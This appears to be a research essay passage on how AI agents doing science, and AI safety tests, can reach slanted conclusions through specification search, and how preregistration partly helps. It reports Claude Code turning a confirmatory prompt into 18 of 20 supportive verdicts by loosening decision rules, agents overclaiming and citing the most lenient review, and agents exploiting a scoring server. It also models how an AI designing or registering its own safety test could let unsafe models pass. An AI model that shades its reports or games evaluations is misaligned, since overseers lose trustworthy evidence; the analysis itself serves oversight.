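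Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, let two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), choose how to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers had tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

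The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which asked people in many countries whether the government should be responsible for jobs, health care, housing and three other things. Each agent had to write a plan before running any analysis, carry it out as written, and finish with a verdict of "support", "lack of support" or "not testable".

### Same estimates, different verdicts

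Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three prompts. The neutral prompt contained only the task. The biased prompt added that the agent was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The confirmatory prompt told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Neutral | Biased | Confirmatory |
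|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: significantly negative estimates | 18.7% | No detectable change | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: verdicts of support | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: significantly negative estimates | 23.4% | No detectable change | 24.7% |
| Codex: verdicts of support | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With the neutral prompt, most estimates from both agents were indistinguishable from zero, as were most from a sample of 20 human teams. Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, Codex 18, and a human team 16.

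The biased prompt had little effect. Both agents' average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. The human teams most opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

The confirmatory prompt changed Claude Code's conclusions far more than its estimates. The rise from 18.7% to 26.0% could be chance, but the rise from 2 verdicts to 18 is too large for that. Codex hardly changed its verdicts. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues take as a sign that the prompt was not steering its choices. But an analyst looking for negative effects would also report fewer positive ones, and with 20 runs the fall may be chance.

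Alizadeh and colleagues trace Claude Code's new verdicts to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what will count as support, such as a significant negative effect on at least four of the six outcomes. Eleven neutral plans and eight confirmatory plans contained such a rule. Among the runs without a rule, at least 10 of the 12 confirmatory ones reported support, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral ones.

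The counts imply that missing rules explain only a small part of the change. No neutral run with a rule reported support, but at least six of the eight confirmatory runs with a rule did. If the prompt had only made rules rarer, the number of supportive verdicts would have risen from two to about three. The larger change came when the agent wrote its conclusion. Ten of the neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only two of the confirmatory ones did. In one confirmatory run, the main test in the agent's plan gave a non-significant result, and the agent switched to a looser counting rule.

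### Why the conclusion misleads more than the estimates

Suppose a reader thinks the hypothesis is 50% likely to be true and does not know that the agent had the confirmatory prompt. Suppose also that a true hypothesis would always produce supportive results, and that a false one would produce them at the rates measured for Claude Code. The reader would then use the rates for the neutral prompt when those for the confirmatory prompt apply.

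| What she reads | Error rate she assumes | Actual error rate | Her belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen estimate, significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 84% | 79% |
| A verdict of support | 10% | 90% | 91% | 53% |

The hidden prompt makes a reader overconfident by 5 percentage points if she reads the estimate and by 38 if she reads the verdict. She would normally be right to trust the verdict more, because it draws on dozens of estimates. If she looked at all the estimates, she would see that about three-quarters of them were not significantly negative, whatever the verdict was.

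A second example shows that an agent's goal can change its conclusion when the data allow either answer. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other had to find no link. Both had to make defensible choices. The first agent reported that an extra 10 units of vitamin D in the blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855).

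Both results could be right, even though their conclusions seem to conflict. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first one found.

In both experiments, a person asked for the result. Alizadeh and colleagues warn against reading their findings as evidence of intentional deception, and suggest that the agent may have been following instructions or trying to write a coherent account. Their evidence on verdicts comes mainly from one agent, one wording and one dataset. The human teams were not given a similar instruction, so it is unclear whether people would resist it better. In the earlier project, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

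In a safety review, the agent's instructions are part of the evidence. An employee who asks an agent to "show that the filter works" wants a particular result, as the sender does in Bayesian persuasion, and a reviewer who sees only the report doesn't know about the request.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom and did not ask for a particular answer. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

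An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and access to the web. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents chose the hypotheses, data, experiments and claims. The authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but relied on hand-picked or artificial data and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. After trying a few signals that failed, the agent working on the detector argued that no signal from inside the model could do better than existing methods. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

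The agents also gave up on ideas early. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The detector agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more attractive. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish and dropped them when the results were negative. One agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the main claim of the agent's own paper. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results or keep trying analyses until one was significant.

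This is evidence against strategic selection in present systems. The agents' goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference, so they had a reason to keep the attractive claims and plenty of opportunity to do so. However, the agents in Anthropic's April experiment, which could query a scoring server, did exploit the score. Perhaps selection is more common when an agent can see its score rise after each attempt.

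But Kirgis and colleagues made only five runs, including two pilots and a check with another model. If 45% of such runs involved selective reporting, five runs in a row without it would still happen about one time in twenty. The agents also knew that researchers were evaluating them, which may have affected their behaviour.

The agents were also not entirely even-handed. They sent drafts to several AI reviewing tools, and only the most lenient one recommended acceptance. Both agents gave that review too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Some collaborators also thought that settling early on a negative result was close to cheating, because it was an easy way to finish a paper. The agents did not have the option of submitting nothing.

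The preference for negative results is less reassuring in a safety test, because finding no problem is what gets a model released. Suppose an agent runs a small, hasty experiment that detects dangerous behaviour in only 30% of unsafe models and never in safe ones. The false-pass rate is then 70%, and in the running example a clean result should raise the human's belief that the model is safe from 60% to only 68%. If she thinks the experiment catches five in six unsafe models, her belief rises to 90% and she releases the model. She then loses 1.92 per model on average, even though the agent has hidden nothing and doesn't prefer a release.

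Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. But it recorded its hypotheses before testing them and reported a negative finding.

### Thousands of specifications at pennies each

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that preregistration should be standard in research that uses AI agents as experimental subjects. Researchers give models economic games, moral dilemmas or social situations and study how they respond. Many safety evaluations have the same form.

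A researcher studying AI behaviour can vary the model, its version, the prompt wording, the randomness of the answers, the handling of refusals and the statistical test. Many combinations are defensible, and trying another takes "seconds and pennies". In a study of people, recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try many combinations. In ordinary AI benchmarking, runs are cheap, but a fixed test set and metric leave less to choose. Experiments on AI behaviour are both cheap and flexible, and a published paper may show only one of the specifications the researcher tried.

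Vaccaro uses anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, to illustrate the problem. She ran every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, 2,430 specifications in all. On her index, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1, so a researcher could choose specifications that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

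Reporting several models does not solve this problem if the researcher picks them after seeing the results. Suppose an effect doesn't hold in general, but the quirks of each model give it a 30% chance of appearing there. Three models chosen in advance would have a 2.7% chance of all showing it. A researcher who tests nine models has a 54% chance of finding at least three that show it, and can then report those three and describe the effect as consistent across them.

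Vaccaro's template asks researchers to record their choices before collecting data.

| What a researcher could otherwise choose later | What the registration fixes |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, randomness settings, limits on length and retries |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word |
| Refused or garbled answers | Whether to exclude, retry or count them |
| Grading by another AI | The grader's version and prompt |
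| Interpretation | Main outcome, statistical test and decision rule |
| Checks on other models or prompts | The complete list, all of which the researcher must report |

Researchers must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results influenced the hypothesis. They can still adapt the design if they write down the rule in advance. For example, the rule could be to use harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

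Horton and colleagues had argued that registration offers little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes a search easy, so registration has to provide the restraint that cost once did. Others might object that any one registered specification is arbitrary. She answers that researchers can register a set of specifications and a rule for combining the results.

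Current practice falls well short of this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined the public record of 24 automated research systems. Developers had released code for 83% of them and disclosed how they selected results for 67%, but released random seeds or run records for only 38%. The 67% figure is rough, because a second coder working from abstracts agreed with the first on only 60% of a sample.

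### What a written plan did not prevent

The social-science experiment indirectly tests registration, since every run began with a written plan. The plans did not prevent Claude Code's 18 supportive verdicts. Most of the confirmatory plans lacked the decision rule that Vaccaro's template would have required. But the agent also reached supportive verdicts in most of the runs that had one, so a written rule is not enough. A person or a simple program, rather than the agent, should apply the rule to the estimates.

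The plans did not limit the amount of analysis either. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied. Extra analyses are harmless if the agent labels them as exploratory, but they give it more results to choose from when it writes the conclusion.

A prose plan can also leave important choices open. Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study. The agents exactly matched about 1% or fewer when given only the study's description of its methods, and all of them when given the original code. Much of the difference came from choices the published text left out, such as how to code people who did not report their income. A registration that fixes the analysis therefore has to include runnable code. Anthropic's frozen method papers did this, with a separate check that the code matched the text. If the researcher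 is an AI, the registration should also include the instructions people gave it.

### Registering a persuasive design

Registering a design does not make it a good one, even if everyone follows the registration exactly. In the running example, the AI could register its five-flaw test in full and an independent team could run it as written, but one in six unsafe models would still pass.

Registration can even help the AI more than the human. Suppose a report's credibility is 0.8 without registration, and that registration and an independent run raise it to 1.

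| Who designs the test | Without registration | With registration |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | No releases; human's payoff 0 | 67% released; human's payoff 0 |
| The human, who chooses a fully revealing test | No releases; human's payoff 0 | 60% released; human's payoff 0.6 |

Registration gives the AI the commitment it lacked, and when the AI designs the test, the AI gets the whole benefit. The human benefits only if she has some control over the design.

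An AI can also explore many specifications and then register only the one that worked. Vaccaro acknowledges that a researcher might do this, and she relies on the disclosure of pilot work and the risk of being caught to discourage it. A log of every run, including pilots, would be a stronger safeguard.

Running the registered test again catches only some of these searches. A result the AI found by luck will usually disappear, but a real result that holds only for a narrow set of specifications will persist. If a model behaves dangerously under 30% of reasonable prompts, an AI that had tried many could register ten from the other 70%. The model would then pass whenever anyone repeated the test.

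The laboratory can counter this by drawing the ten prompts at random from the whole range, which the AI must register first. The chance of missing the problem then falls to 2.8%. This works only if the registered range includes the prompts that reveal the danger, so people still have to check what the AI left out.

Fa and Culjak instead propose requiring every claim to come with a serious attempt to refute it. An agent that can produce an analysis with little effort can also use little effort to look for ways it fails. They add that more analysis of the same data cannot settle most scientific questions, because they require new experiments, which are slow and expensive in medicine. Experiments on an AI model are much easier to repeat with new prompts, which helps a reviewer test claims just as it helps an AI carry out specification search. The reviewer, or an agent rewarded for finding failures,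 would need access to the model and the freedom to run tests the AI had not proposed.
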